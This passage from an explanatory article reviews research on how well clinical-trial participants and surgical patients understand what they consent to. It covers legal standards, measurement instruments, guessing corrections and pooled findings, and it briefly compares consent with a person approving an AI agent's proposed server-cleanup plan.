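# How well patients understand what they consent to, and what that implies for people approving AI plans

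## What is a patient supposed to understand before consenting?

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to a treatment or study after a doctor or researcher has explained what it involves. Surgeons ask for it before they operate, and researchers ask for it before they enrol anyone in a clinical trial, a study that tests a treatment on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor cannot legitimately carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult without it, even if the intervention would help the patient and every expert recommends it. The exception is when refusal would put other people in serious danger.

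Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how much patients and trial participants understand of what they are told, and many studies have found large gaps. The same question now arises when people approve or refuse actions that AI systems propose. Judging the size of a gap requires knowing what the person should have understood, and doctors, regulators and researchers use slightly different lists of what that includes.

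### The five parts of consent

The usual analysis divides consent into voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and decision. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), a review of 103 studies, defines each of them for research. Voluntariness means that nobody coerces or persuades the person into taking part. Capacity is the ability to make the decision, which depends on being able to understand the information. Disclosure means that the researcher tells the person what the study is, its purpose, its risks and potential benefits, and the alternatives to joining. Understanding means that the person comprehends this information and sees its relevance to her own situation. The decision is the choice to take part or not.

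Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A heavily sedated patient may lack capacity however well the surgeon explains the operation, and a prisoner who fears for his parole may fully understand a clinical trial and still not be free to refuse it. Researchers who study understanding mostly assume that patients have capacity. Tam and colleagues excluded studies of patients with cognitive deficits, and so did *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of 14 questionnaire studies.

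The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use a longer list of seven elements, set out in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent*. They add the doctor's recommendation of a plan, which the patient should understand along with the facts, and they separate deciding in favour of a plan from authorising someone to carry it out.

### An invented trial

Trials rely on a few ideas that most people have little reason to meet elsewhere. Suppose researchers have a new tablet that may prevent migraine. They enrol 600 adults who have migraine on at least four days a month. Half take the new tablet daily for six months, and the other half take a placebo, which here is a tablet that looks and tastes the same but contains no drug. Everyone keeps a headache diary, and at the end the researchers compare the number of migraine days in the two groups. In earlier studies, about 1 person in 10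 felt drowsy on the new tablet, and about 1 in 200 developed liver inflammation that cleared up after they stopped taking it.

A computer assigns each patient one of the two tablets by chance, with even odds, which is called randomisation. If the doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the people with the worst headaches, and a difference in results could come from the patients as easily as from the tablets. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. It also means that nothing about a patient's own headaches affects which tablet she gets. If she thinks the clinic will pick the one that suits her, she holds the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that the researchers designed the trial to give her the treatment best for her.

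The trial includes a placebo because people with migraine often improve without any drug. Attacks come and go, people tend to join trials during a bad spell, and expecting relief can itself bring some. The researchers credit the new tablet only with improvement beyond what they see in the placebo group. The drawback for participants is an even chance of spending six months on a tablet with no drug in it.

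The migraine trial is double-blind, which means that neither the participants nor the clinic staff know who is getting which tablet until the end. A woman who knew that she was on placebo might record more headaches or drop out, and a doctor who knew might question her differently. A participant therefore has to understand both that she won't know which tablet she is getting and that her doctor won't know either. She could understand the first and still believe that her doctor knows. Three of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed score these two points separately.

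In phase I trials, researchers give a new drug to a small group of people to find a safe dose. These are often healthy volunteers, but in cancer research they are usually patients. In phase II, researchers look for signs that the drug works and record side effects in perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred patients. In phase III, to which the migraine trial belongs, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, usually with randomisation. In phase IV, they monitor the drug after regulators have approved it. The phase affects what a participant can reasonably hope for. Someone who joins a phase I cancer trial mainly helps researchers learn about dose and safety, and if she joins expecting a cure, she has misunderstood the trial's purpose.

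### The components for a trial and for an operation

A component of consent is one item that a person should understand. Tam and colleagues collected studies that tested at least one component from a fixed list. Applied to the migraine trial, most of that list looks like this:

| Component | What a participant in the migraine trial should understand |
|---|---|
| Nature of the study | She is taking part in research, not receiving ordinary care |
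| Purpose | The researchers want to know whether the new tablet reduces migraine days |
| Comparison | Some participants take the new tablet and others take a placebo |
| Randomisation | A computer assigns her tablet by chance |
| Placebo | She has an even chance of taking a tablet with no drug in it |
| Risks and side effects | The new tablet makes about 1 person in 10 drowsy and inflames the liver in about 1 in 200 |
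| Potential benefits | She may have fewer migraines, or she may not |
| Voluntary participation | She can say no, and her usual care will go on as before |
| Freedom to withdraw | She can stop at any time |
| Alternative after withdrawal | Her own doctor can prescribe an existing preventive drug |
| Confidentiality | The researchers will not reveal her personal information |

The reviewers also recorded whether participants could name at least one risk, which is easier than knowing the main ones, and whether they held the therapeutic misconception. Their list does not include blinding.

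Researchers must tell participants some things that reviewers don't check they understood, and the reverse is also true. The US rule on consent to research that federal agencies conduct or support, *45 CFR § 46.116* (2019), requires investigators to disclose the study's purpose, duration and procedures, the foreseeable risks, the benefits to the participant or others, the alternatives, the degree of confidentiality, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. They must also tell her whom to contact with questions, whether researchers may reuse her data or samples later and, if the study carries more than minimal risk, whether she can get compensation or treatment for an injury. Tam and colleagues' list has no counterpart to these last three items. Conversely, the rule does not name randomisation or placebo, which investigators have to cover when they describe the procedures.

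A surgical patient has less to learn, since nobody assigns her treatment by chance and the surgeon proposes it for her own good. She usually needs to understand the diagnosis, the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. For example, a woman of 70 has a narrowed artery in her neck (the diagnosis). Her surgeon offers to open the artery and clear out the fatty deposit (the procedure), which would lower her chance of a stroke over the coming years (the benefit). The operation itself causes a stroke in 2 patients out of 100 (the risk). She could instead take medicines and leave the artery alone (an alternative). Even this short list can confuse a patient, because a stroke is both what the operation is meant to prevent and what it might cause.

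### Comprehension, recall and appreciation

Suppose a nurse asks this woman, the day after her consultation, what the main danger of the operation is, and she answers "a 2% risk of stroke". She has shown recall, the ability to repeat disclosed information later, but she may not know what the phrase means. To show comprehension, which is grasping the meaning, she would need to explain that about 2 of every 100 people who have the operation suffer a stroke because of it, that a stroke can take away speech or the use of an arm, and that this danger is separate from the one she faces if she refuses surgery.

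She might manage all of that and still say the figure has nothing to do with her, because strokes happen to frail people and she isn't frail. She would then lack appreciation, which means recognizing that the information applies to oneself. But a patient can have good reasons to think that her own risk differs from the average. Her surgeon may have a better record than most, or she may be healthier than the patients the figure is based on. A tester therefore has to find out both whether she dismisses the figure and why.

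Patients can also forget what they once understood. A month later the woman may not remember the 2%, but if she weighed it properly when she signed, forgetting it doesn't make her consent any worse. Yet researchers most often measure recall. In all but one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the questionnaire tested what participants remembered of the consent form; in the other, participants could look up the answers in the form. A low score on a memory test may therefore reflect poor understanding or ordinary forgetting. A patient's own statement that she understood isn't enough evidence either, which is why the two reviewers excluded studies that asked only for people's impressions.

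### Where the requirement comes from, and what the law regulates

The modern requirement in research goes back to the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi Germany. In 1947 the judges at Nuremberg set ten conditions for experiments on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. The first is voluntary consent, which includes "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of the experiment. Before the person agrees, the experimenter must tell them its nature, duration, purpose and methods, its hazards, and its possible effects on health. Everyone who starts or directs the experiment also has a personal duty, which they may not delegate, to check the quality of the consent. In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, adopted its own principles for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki.

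Consent to treatment developed separately, largely in the courts. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, an American federal appeal court, considered the case of a 19-year-old clerk who had gone into hospital with back pain and come out partly paralysed. His surgeon had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which he put at around 1%, because he thought it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The court ordered a new trial. It held that medical custom does not determine what doctors must disclose, and that doctors must explain the options and dangers in plain language without waiting for questions, since few patients would know what to ask.

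Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires what doctors customarily tell patients, the reasonable person standard requires what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard requires what this particular patient would find relevant. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) combines the last two. Mrs Montgomery's doctor had not warned her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The judges ruled that a risk is material, and the doctor should mention it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. They added that a percentage cannot determine whether a risk is material. In an Australian case they relied on, the patient was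 already blind in one eye, and the risk was blindness in the other.

All of these are standards for disclosure. The American judges said in a footnote that a doctor meets the duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor, does not fully grasp it. The British judgment comes closer to requiring understanding. Doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of material risks, and the aim of the conversation is for her to understand. Overwhelming her with technical detail or getting her signature on a form is not enough. But a doctor who has taken reasonable care does not breach the duty merely because the patient misunderstood.

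Research rules follow a similar pattern. The US regulation requires investigators to use understandable language and to begin with a concise summary that helps people see why they might or might not want to join, but it includes no test of whether they understood. PRIM&R, an American association for people who oversee research ethics, has noted on its blog that there are no specific requirements for ensuring comprehension. European law goes further on paper. The EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation requires someone to verify, in an interview before the trial, that the participant has understood the information, but it does not prescribe a method. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when a person has understood only part of what she was told.

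The focus on disclosure rests on an assumption that patients can understand what they are told. The court in *Canterbury* wrote that a patient who cannot follow a plain explanation "at least in a rough way" must be exceptional, but it cited no measurements of patients' understanding.

### Approving an AI plan

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An AI plan is the set of actions the agent proposes, and the approver is the person who has to agree before the plan, or a single action in it, goes ahead. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on a company server. The agent proposes to delete the log files older than a month, delete a folder of old backups, and restart the database, and she approves or refuses. This resembles consent because, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a person consents to an act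 under a certain description, and the engineer likewise agrees to the plan as the agent has described it. Unlike a patient, she isn't agreeing to have something done to her body, and a bad plan may harm customers who never saw it. Still, the medical terms carry over fairly directly, with the agent's list of actions as the disclosure. Comprehension includes knowing that a restart will cut customers off for several minutes, and appreciation includes seeing that the backup folder holds the only copy of her own team's work.

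## How is understanding measured, and how much does the method change the result?

A researcher can test whether a woman in the migraine trial understands randomisation by asking her to mark the statement "a computer picks my tablet by chance" as true or false, or by asking her who decides which tablet she gets and writing down her answer. She may mark the statement correctly but be unable to answer the open question, because the statement already contains the idea of chance and she only has to accept it. Researchers use both kinds of question, and ask them at any time from before patients sign the consent form to years after the trial. Two groups who understood a trial equally well can therefore get quite different scores.

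### The instruments

*Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies, which used standard questionnaires, quizzes written for a single trial, interviews, or recordings of the conversation between recruiter and patient. Standard questionnaires allow comparisons between trials, but their statements have to be general enough to fit all of them. A quiz for the migraine trial can include a question about liver inflammation, but its scores can't be compared with those from a vaccine trial.

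Interviewers usually ask open questions and grade the replies. In the Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test, an investigator reads out 14 questions, such as "What is the purpose of the study?", and writes down the answers word for word. A correct answer earns 2 points, a correct but incomplete one earns 1, and a wrong answer or silence earns 0. In the migraine trial, "to see whether people on the new tablet have fewer migraine days than people on the dummy one" would earn 2 points, and "to test a tablet" would probably earn 1, though graders can disagree about such cases.

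In teach-back, a doctor asks the patient to explain the information in her own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice with children, in which doctors typically judge whether a child can consent by asking the child to explain the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. An explanation can reveal a misunderstanding that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. But a patient can also repeat the doctor's phrases, so the doctor may need to ask follow-up questions. Because the doctor corrects her, her last explanation partly reflects the teaching, so a researcher who wants to know how well the original disclosure worked has to score her first attempt.

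The instruments vary a good deal in length and in how much work they demand:

| Instrument | How it works | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) | The participant judges 20 statements, then rates her own understanding of 14 topics | 7 minutes |
| Deaconess test | An investigator asks 14 open questions and gives 0 to 2 points for each answer | 7 minutes |
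| Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol | A researcher asks 15 questions by telephone and gives 0 or 1 point for each | 8 minutes |
| MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research | A trained interviewer asks 21 open questions and gives 0 to 2 points for each answer | 15–20 minutes |
| Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire | An interviewer reads out 26 questions in the participant's own language, and she can answer by pointing at symbols on a screen | 22 minutes |
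| Participatory and Informed Consent tool | A researcher listens to the recruitment conversation and scores, on 25 points, what the recruiter conveyed and what the patient understood | 56 minutes |

Researchers developed the digitised questionnaire in The Gambia for people who read little or not at all. A written test would partly measure how well they read.

*Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* (Gillies, Duthie and colleagues, 2018) examined 14 instruments with 179 questions and found no universally agreed measure of good consent. About 87% of the questions test understanding or knowledge. Only eight test appreciation, which is whether people apply the information to themselves, and all eight come from two instruments for people whose capacity to consent is in doubt. One of these is the MacArthur tool, whose interviewers ask whether the participant believes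 that researchers invited her mainly for her own benefit. A researcher who uses one of the other twelve instruments learns little about appreciation.

Sherman, Kilby and colleagues (2021), in *Adequacy of measures of informed consent in medical practice*, found 16 scales for measuring informed consent to ordinary treatment, but none covers the information given, comprehension and voluntariness together.

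### Scoring the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire

Joffe and colleagues published the QuIC in 2001 for people in American cancer trials. Faisal and colleagues found that researchers had used it more than any other instrument, but rated the evidence for its reliability and validity as low. They suspect that researchers choose it because it is quick.

Part A tests knowledge by asking the participant to mark each statement "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Part B measures self-perceived understanding by asking her to rate how well she understood each topic on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very well". *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* (Shiono, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) describes the scoring. In Part A, a right answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0. In Part B, the ratings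 earn 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The score for each part is the average over its items.

Shiono and colleagues gave a Japanese version of the questionnaire, with 16 statements in Part A, to healthy women in their forties who had joined a trial of ultrasound screening for breast cancer. The women averaged 78.2 on Part A and 82.2 on Part B. A woman who ticked "unsure" for every Part A statement would score 50, and one who guessed between "agree" and "disagree" would average 50 too. A score of 78.2 is therefore a little over halfway from knowing nothing to full marks, and doesn't mean that the women understood 78% of the material. For example, on the item about who pays for treatment if the trial injures someone, about 34% of the women who answered were right, 51% were unsure and 15% were wrong, which gives a score of about 59.

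Reviewers can confuse mean scores with percentages of participants too. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska list a Swedish study in which participants had a mean score of 96.2 on voluntary participation, but in their text they report this as 96% of participants. They contrast it with 53.6% in a Korean study, which asked whether doctors should refrain from persuading patients to join. The gap between the two figures has a lot to do with what the researchers asked.

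Wording may also affect scores within a single questionnaire. Four of the 16 Japanese statements are deliberately false, so that someone who agrees with everything cannot get full marks. On average, about 73% of the women answered each true statement correctly, compared with 44% for each false one. The false statements may have covered harder topics, since two of them concerned the trial's risks and its experimental tests, or some women may have agreed with whatever they read. Researchers would have to present each fact in both true and false forms to separate these explanations.

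The answers weren't very stable either. Twenty-one women completed the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Agreement between their two sets of answers to the tested item on risks was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

### Open questions, closed questions and guesses

Tam and colleagues compared studies that used open questions with studies that used closed ones, in which people choose from a list. With open questions, fewer participants understood the purpose of the trial, that taking part was voluntary, and that they could withdraw, and fewer could name a risk. The type of question made no significant difference for randomisation, benefits, side effects or three other components. Too few studies covered the remaining components to compare them.

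Because this compares different studies, those with open questions may also have differed in which patients they recruited or how well staff explained the trial. Randomly assigning participants in one trial to open or closed questions would be a cleaner test. Tam and colleagues also graded each study's evaluation on seven criteria, such as whether it described its questionnaire and its timing, and found that the grade made no difference to patients' scores. But most of the criteria concern how fully researchers reported their methods, so a study that fully described a very easy quiz could still get a high grade.

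There are good reasons to expect closed questions to give higher scores. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that a multiple-choice item contains the right answer, so it tests whether people recognise the information, which is easier than recalling it. People can also guess, and someone who knows nothing will on average get half of true/false items right, a third of items with three options, and a quarter of items with four.

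If researchers know the number of options, they can estimate how many people really knew the answer. Let u be the share who know it, and suppose everyone else picks at random among k options. The share who answer correctly, p, is then

p = u + (1 − u)/k

which rearranges to

u = (kp − 1)/(k − 1).

Suppose 100 people answer a true/false question and 75 get it right. That score would be expected if 50 knew the answer and 50 guessed, with 25 guessing correctly. With four options, the same score would be expected if about 67 knew the answer and 33 guessed, with about 8 guessing correctly. The table gives the estimated share who knew the answer for three observed scores.

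| Options | 60% correct | 75% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true/false) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 63% | 85% |
| 4 | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 88% |

The correction for guessing matters most when scores are middling and questions have few answer options. Researchers would expect a score of 60% on a true/false question if only one person in five knew the answer and the rest guessed.

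All of this assumes that people either know the answer or choose blindly, but real participants often do neither. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a one-in-two chance of guessing right, so the formula with k = 4 overestimates how many people know the answer. Others hold a wrong belief and always choose the wrong answer, which makes the formula's estimate too low. Suppose 10% of participants are sure that their doctor picks the tablet, and 75% get a true/false item on randomisation right. The other 15% guessed wrong, so about another 15% guessed right and 60% knew the answer, but the formula gives 50%. An "unsure" option also changes the results, because people who would have guessed can tick it instead.

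For the same reason, the formula doesn't work for the pooled proportions of Tam and colleagues, which run from about 52% to 76%. The studies they pooled mixed open and closed questions, so there is no single value of k.

### Facts and inferences

A participant may know all the facts on the form and still not see what follows from them. In the migraine trial, an inferential question might be whether the clinic would move her to the other tablet if her headaches got worse. If the form doesn't say, she has to work it out from the fact that a computer assigned her tablet and the staff don't know which one it is.

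Chan and colleagues included one inferential question in their study at a children's hospital in Toronto. They recruited 206 people from a rheumatology clinic and analysed the answers of 175, of whom 99 were parents or other caregivers and 76 were patients aged 10 to 18. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of nearly seven minutes or read a consent form about a registry that collects the medical records of people with juvenile idiopathic arthritis for research. After a staff member answered any questions, participants took a 12-item true/false test. Eleven items covered facts about the registry, and the inferential one asked whether the participant was eligible to join it.

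On the factual items, the video group got 90.8% right and the written group 89.3%. On eligibility, the figures were 35.2% and 35.6%. The format made no real difference to scores on either kind of question.

Corrected for guesses, the factual scores suggest that around 80% knew the answer to a typical item. The correction doesn't work for the eligibility scores, because it gives 2 × 0.352 − 1, or about −0.30, and the share of people who know an answer can't be negative. Random guessing would have produced scores of around 50%, so many participants must have believed the wrong answer. About 30% must have been mistaken if everyone else was guessing, and more if some people knew the right answer. Most participants were ineligible, and only 20 of the 76 patients had juvenile idiopathic arthritis. Patients could naturally assume that they qualify for a study if staff at their own clinic show them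 a consent video.

This result rests on one imperfect question. Sixteen patients had no diagnosis yet, so they could hardly have been sure whether they were eligible. A mother asked whether "you" are eligible may have answered for herself or for her child. Chan and colleagues suggest that inferential questions may be harder, or that neither format explained eligibility well. The result doesn't establish how large the gap between factual and inferential scores usually is, but it shows that a group can score 90% on factual questions while many of its members are wrong about their own case.

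### Late tests and closed books

Researchers have tested people at times ranging from within an hour of the consent conversation to years later. The largest sample in Tam and colleagues' review was 1,789 people from an American cholesterol trial, who were interviewed about five years after the trial. Across the studies, the later the test, the fewer participants could name a risk or understood confidentiality. Delay had no significant effect on understanding of the other components, including purpose, randomisation and the freedom to withdraw. Perhaps clinic visits keep reminding people that they are in a study they can leave, while nobody mentions the confidentiality terms again.

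A late test may understate what participants understood when they consented, because they have since forgotten some of it, or overstate it, because they learned more during the trial. Researchers can detect these changes by testing the same people soon after consent and again later. In 37 of the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested more than once. In 12 studies, including some of those 37, they tested people before consent, which left time to correct mistakes.

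Closed-book questionnaires also don't account for the copy of the consent form that people usually take home. Forgetting the emergency phone number doesn't endanger a participant who knows it is on the form. Forgetting that a symptom could be serious is worse, because she won't think to check.

An open-book test partly measures how easy the consent form is to search. In the one open-book study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, which came from Italy, the share of correct answers ranged from about 35% to 97% on the trial's benefits and from 7% to 100% on its risks, depending on whether participants found the relevant passage. Such a test is useful for evaluating a form, but researchers learn little from it about what someone had in mind when she signed.

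### Who answers and who asks

Response rates ranged from 9.3% to 100% in the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled. In the Japanese screening study, 376 of 745 women returned the questionnaire, and 85% of those who did knew that chance had determined which screening they got. The figure for all 745 would be 43% if none of the others knew and 92% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who fill in a questionnaire about a trial have probably paid more attention to the trial than people who don't, so the 85% is more likely to be too high than too low.

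The interviewer may also influence the answers. If the nurse who recruited a patient later asks whether she felt free to refuse, the patient may say yes out of politeness, and the nurse may prompt her or mark a vague reply generously. But a patient may also speak more freely to someone she knows. Tam and colleagues wanted to check whether it mattered if interviewers were investigators in the original trial, but couldn't because only 79 of their 135 data sets included that information.

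### No agreed pass mark

Even if researchers did all of this well, they couldn't say whether a participant who scored 75% understood enough. In *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) looked at 16 earlier reviews and found no consensus on what counts as "informed". Shiono and colleagues called their participants' average scores "generally acceptable" without giving a threshold, although only about 14% of the women correctly answered whether the trial carried extra risks.

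Any pass mark also has to allow for lucky guesses. On a true/false test of 12 items with a pass mark of 9, someone who knew nothing would have about a 7% chance of passing. Someone who knew six answers and guessed the other six would have about a 66% chance. With four options per question, the second person's chance falls to about 17%.

A total score also doesn't show which items a person missed. A participant in the migraine trial could get 11 out of 12 and be wrong only about the liver inflammation, or only about the name of the sponsor. The testers would have to decide which items everyone must get right, and patients differ in what they want to know. In a surgical trial that Sprosen and colleagues cite, 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details.

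## How much do people who join clinical trials understand?

On average, about three-quarters of people in clinical trials understand that they are taking part in research and that they can leave, but only about half understand that chance decides which treatment they get. These averages come from a review by Tam and colleagues of 103 studies published up to October 2013. The studies tested real participants, or parents and guardians who had agreed to a trial on a child's behalf. Some studies covered several groups, so the analysis includes 135 groups of between 8 and 1,789 people. The review left out studies that tried to improve understanding, so the figures describe ordinary practice.

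| Component | Pooled proportion who understood | 95% confidence interval | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% | 79 |
| Nature of the study (it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% | 48 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% | 51 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% | 34 |
| Purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% | 68 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% | 51 |
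| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% | 21 |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% | 28 |
| Knowing that the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% | 16 |
| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% | 28 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% | 32 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% | 15 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% | 33 |

The order of the top four components means little, because their intervals overlap almost completely. But the gap between withdrawal and randomisation is much too large to be explained by which studies the reviewers happened to find. About 67% understood the risks, but only 55% could name one. A participant in the migraine trial might agree that the tablet has side effects but be unable to name drowsiness or liver inflammation.

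### Averages over very different trials

The reviewers pooled the results with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true share of people who understand differs from trial to trial, and estimates the average. A cohort of 1,789 people counts for more than a cohort of 8, but far less than the 224 times as much it would count if the reviewers had simply combined all the participants. For some components, small studies clustered on one side of the average, which can happen when researchers leave certain results unpublished. In those cases the reviewers added estimates for the missing studies.

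The confidence intervals measure uncertainty about the average, so a single trial can fall far outside them. For example, if 50% of participants understood randomisation in each of ten trials and 98% did in each of ten others, the average would be 74%, with an interval of roughly 63% to 85%. None of the twenty trials would fall within that interval.

Real results are almost as scattered. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, who searched the literature in late 2019 and early 2020, did not pool their 14 questionnaire studies. For randomisation, they list these shares of correct answers:

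| Participants | Correct on randomisation |
|---|---|
| Argentina, rheumatology | 10% |
| Canada, three specialties | 20–66%, depending on the specialty |
| South Korea, several specialties | 49.8% |
| United States, rheumatoid arthritis | 50% |
| Mali, malaria vaccine | 68% (randomisation and placebo together) |
| United Kingdom, parents of children in a trial | 75% |
| Sweden, cancer | over 80% |
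| United States, HIV vaccine | 68–96%, depending on the group |

Some of this spread comes from what people were asked and when. The Canadian researchers questioned people two months to five years after consent, while the American vaccine researchers questioned people before they signed.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's summary is bleaker than their table. They write that only a small minority understood placebo, randomisation and risks, yet at least half of the participants were right about randomisation in five of these eight studies. The share who understood placebo ranged from 13% in a Canadian eye trial to 87% in the American arthritis trial. They may mean that few people understood all three, which is more plausible. They also present two figures as their own results, 69.6% for purpose and 54.9% for naming a risk, that are identical to Tam and colleagues' pooled proportions.

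Reviewers disagree about whether to average such results. Tam and colleagues acknowledge advice to describe very different studies one by one, but they pooled theirs to look for causes of the differences. Mandava, Pace and colleagues (2012), in *The quality of informed consent*, decided that their 47 studies, published between 1966 and 2010, were too dissimilar to combine. The averages are therefore better for comparing how well people understand different aspects of a trial than for predicting what people in a particular trial will understand. Both teams found that participants understood randomisation and placebo less well than other aspects, and Mandava and colleagues found this in both richer and poorer countries.

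### Education, illness and age

Tam and colleagues checked whether understanding varied with the characteristics of the cohort. In cohorts with less education, fewer people understood the nature of the study, placebo, randomisation and the freedom to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature of the study, its benefits or confidentiality, or to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand randomisation, voluntary participation and the freedom to withdraw. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to understand the nature of the study and the freedom to withdraw, which the reviewers could not explain. Sex made no difference.

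Participants in phase I trials, the early ones that look for a safe dose, were less likely to understand the trial's purpose and more likely to hold the therapeutic misconception, but more likely to understand the risks and to know that they could leave.

The reviewers ran 114 of these comparisons, including those on factors such as question type and timing, and 23 were statistically significant. If none of the characteristics mattered, about six would be significant by chance. Most of the 23 effects are therefore probably real, but a few may be due to chance, and we can't tell which ones.

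Like the comparison of open and closed questions, these comparisons are between whole cohorts, and cohorts with little schooling may also have had worse forms or busier staff. Comparisons inside a single trial avoid part of this problem. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* (Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues, 2008) found that consent in a South African trial was better among parents with more education, and also where more experienced staff had obtained it. Better-educated participants also understood more in Botswana.

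However, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska also include a study of malaria vaccine trials in Mali and the United States in which 93% to 98% of participants in the groups tested knew that they could withdraw. Only 3% to 17% of the Malian parents could read, depending on the site, and most signed with a fingerprint, but the researchers found that literacy did not significantly affect understanding. They originally wrote the questionnaire to teach participants, not to test them, which may have helped. Even so, people who cannot read a consent form can learn at least some of what is in it.

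### Richer and poorer countries

Mandava and colleagues tested the common belief that consent is worse in poorer countries and concluded that it oversimplifies the evidence. They found no substantial difference in how well people understood a trial's purpose. The share who understood it ranged from 10% to 100% in richer countries and from 26% to 90% in poorer ones. Within poorer countries, understanding of randomisation ranged from 19% of parents in a Ugandan malaria treatment trial to 90% of parents in a Malian vaccine trial.

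Richer and poorer countries differed most clearly in whether participants knew they could refuse or withdraw. More than 75% knew this in 15 of the 18 studies from richer countries that tested it, while fewer than half knew in 5 of the 15 studies from poorer countries. Only 10% of mothers in one Malian malaria vaccine trial knew they could take their child out at any time, although more than 90% of participants in another knew they could leave. In an American trial for children with cancer, 90% of English-speaking parents from the ethnic majority knew they could withdraw their child, compared with 78% of English-speaking minority parents and 60% of minority parents who did not speak English.

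A participant who says she can't leave a trial may be right. In a South African HIV trial, 93% of the women knew they had the right to quit, but 98% believed the hospital would not let them. In one of the Malian trials, 44% of parents said they would lose access to health care if they withdrew. If these fears were justified, a clearer consent form would not have helped the South African women, who already knew they had the right to quit. Few of the researchers asked participants why they felt unable to leave.

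### Knowing the design and applying it to oneself

A few of the studies that Mandava and colleagues reviewed tested appreciation by asking participants both how the trial worked and what that meant for them. In an American trial for rheumatoid arthritis, 87% of participants said that some people would get a placebo, but only 50% thought that they could get it themselves. So at least 37% knew that some people would get a placebo but did not think they could be among them. A test that asked only the first question would have counted them as understanding placebo.

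In the Ugandan malaria trial, 84% of parents remembered hearing about how the researchers assigned treatments, but only 19% knew that the children would not all get the same treatment.

A Thai HIV trial showed the reverse of the American pattern. About 31% of participants knew that half of the group would get the experimental drug, while 48% said they themselves had a 50/50 chance of getting it. Some may have understood their own chances without thinking about the group. But people also say "50/50" when they have no idea, so some of the 48% were probably guessing.

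### Thirty years without a measurable improvement

Tam and colleagues found no significant change in understanding of any component over about 30 years. They dropped four early studies to concentrate on the 20 years after the World Health Organization issued guidelines on running trials properly, and found no change there either. The result was the same for the most recent 13 years. They offer four possible explanations:

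- As many people understand as ever will.
- Trials have become more complicated, so consent takes longer and is harder to follow.
- Researchers have not put enough effort into improving consent.
- The analysis lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

The first is hard to believe for randomisation, which more than 80% of participants understood in some studies. Improved consent forms also raise scores, so understanding can improve. The second and third may both be true, but the review did not measure how complex the trials were or how much effort went into consent.

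A rough calculation supports the fourth explanation for some components. The interval for randomisation, 41.3% to 62.7%, rests on 33 cohorts. The standard deviation s, which is how far a typical cohort lay from the average, is then about

s = (62.7 − 41.3) / (2 × 1.96) × √33 ≈ 31 percentage points.

The years in which researchers published their studies have a standard deviation of about 7. If the 33 cohorts are spread out in the same way, the standard error of a straight trend line is about

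31 / (7 × √33) ≈ 0.77 points a year.

A trend has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. For randomisation, that means about 1.5 points a year, or 30 points over 20 years, so understanding could have risen from 40% to 60% in that time without the analysis detecting it. For the freedom to withdraw, which had 79 cohorts and less scatter, the threshold is about 14 points over 20 years. The review is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in knowledge of the right to withdraw, but weak evidence about randomisation, and weaker still about placebo, which researchers tested in only 15 cohorts.

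### How many people understand several things at once?

Someone who knows that she is in a study but not that she can leave it has understood only part of what she agreed to. A table that reports understanding of each part separately doesn't show how many people understood all of them.

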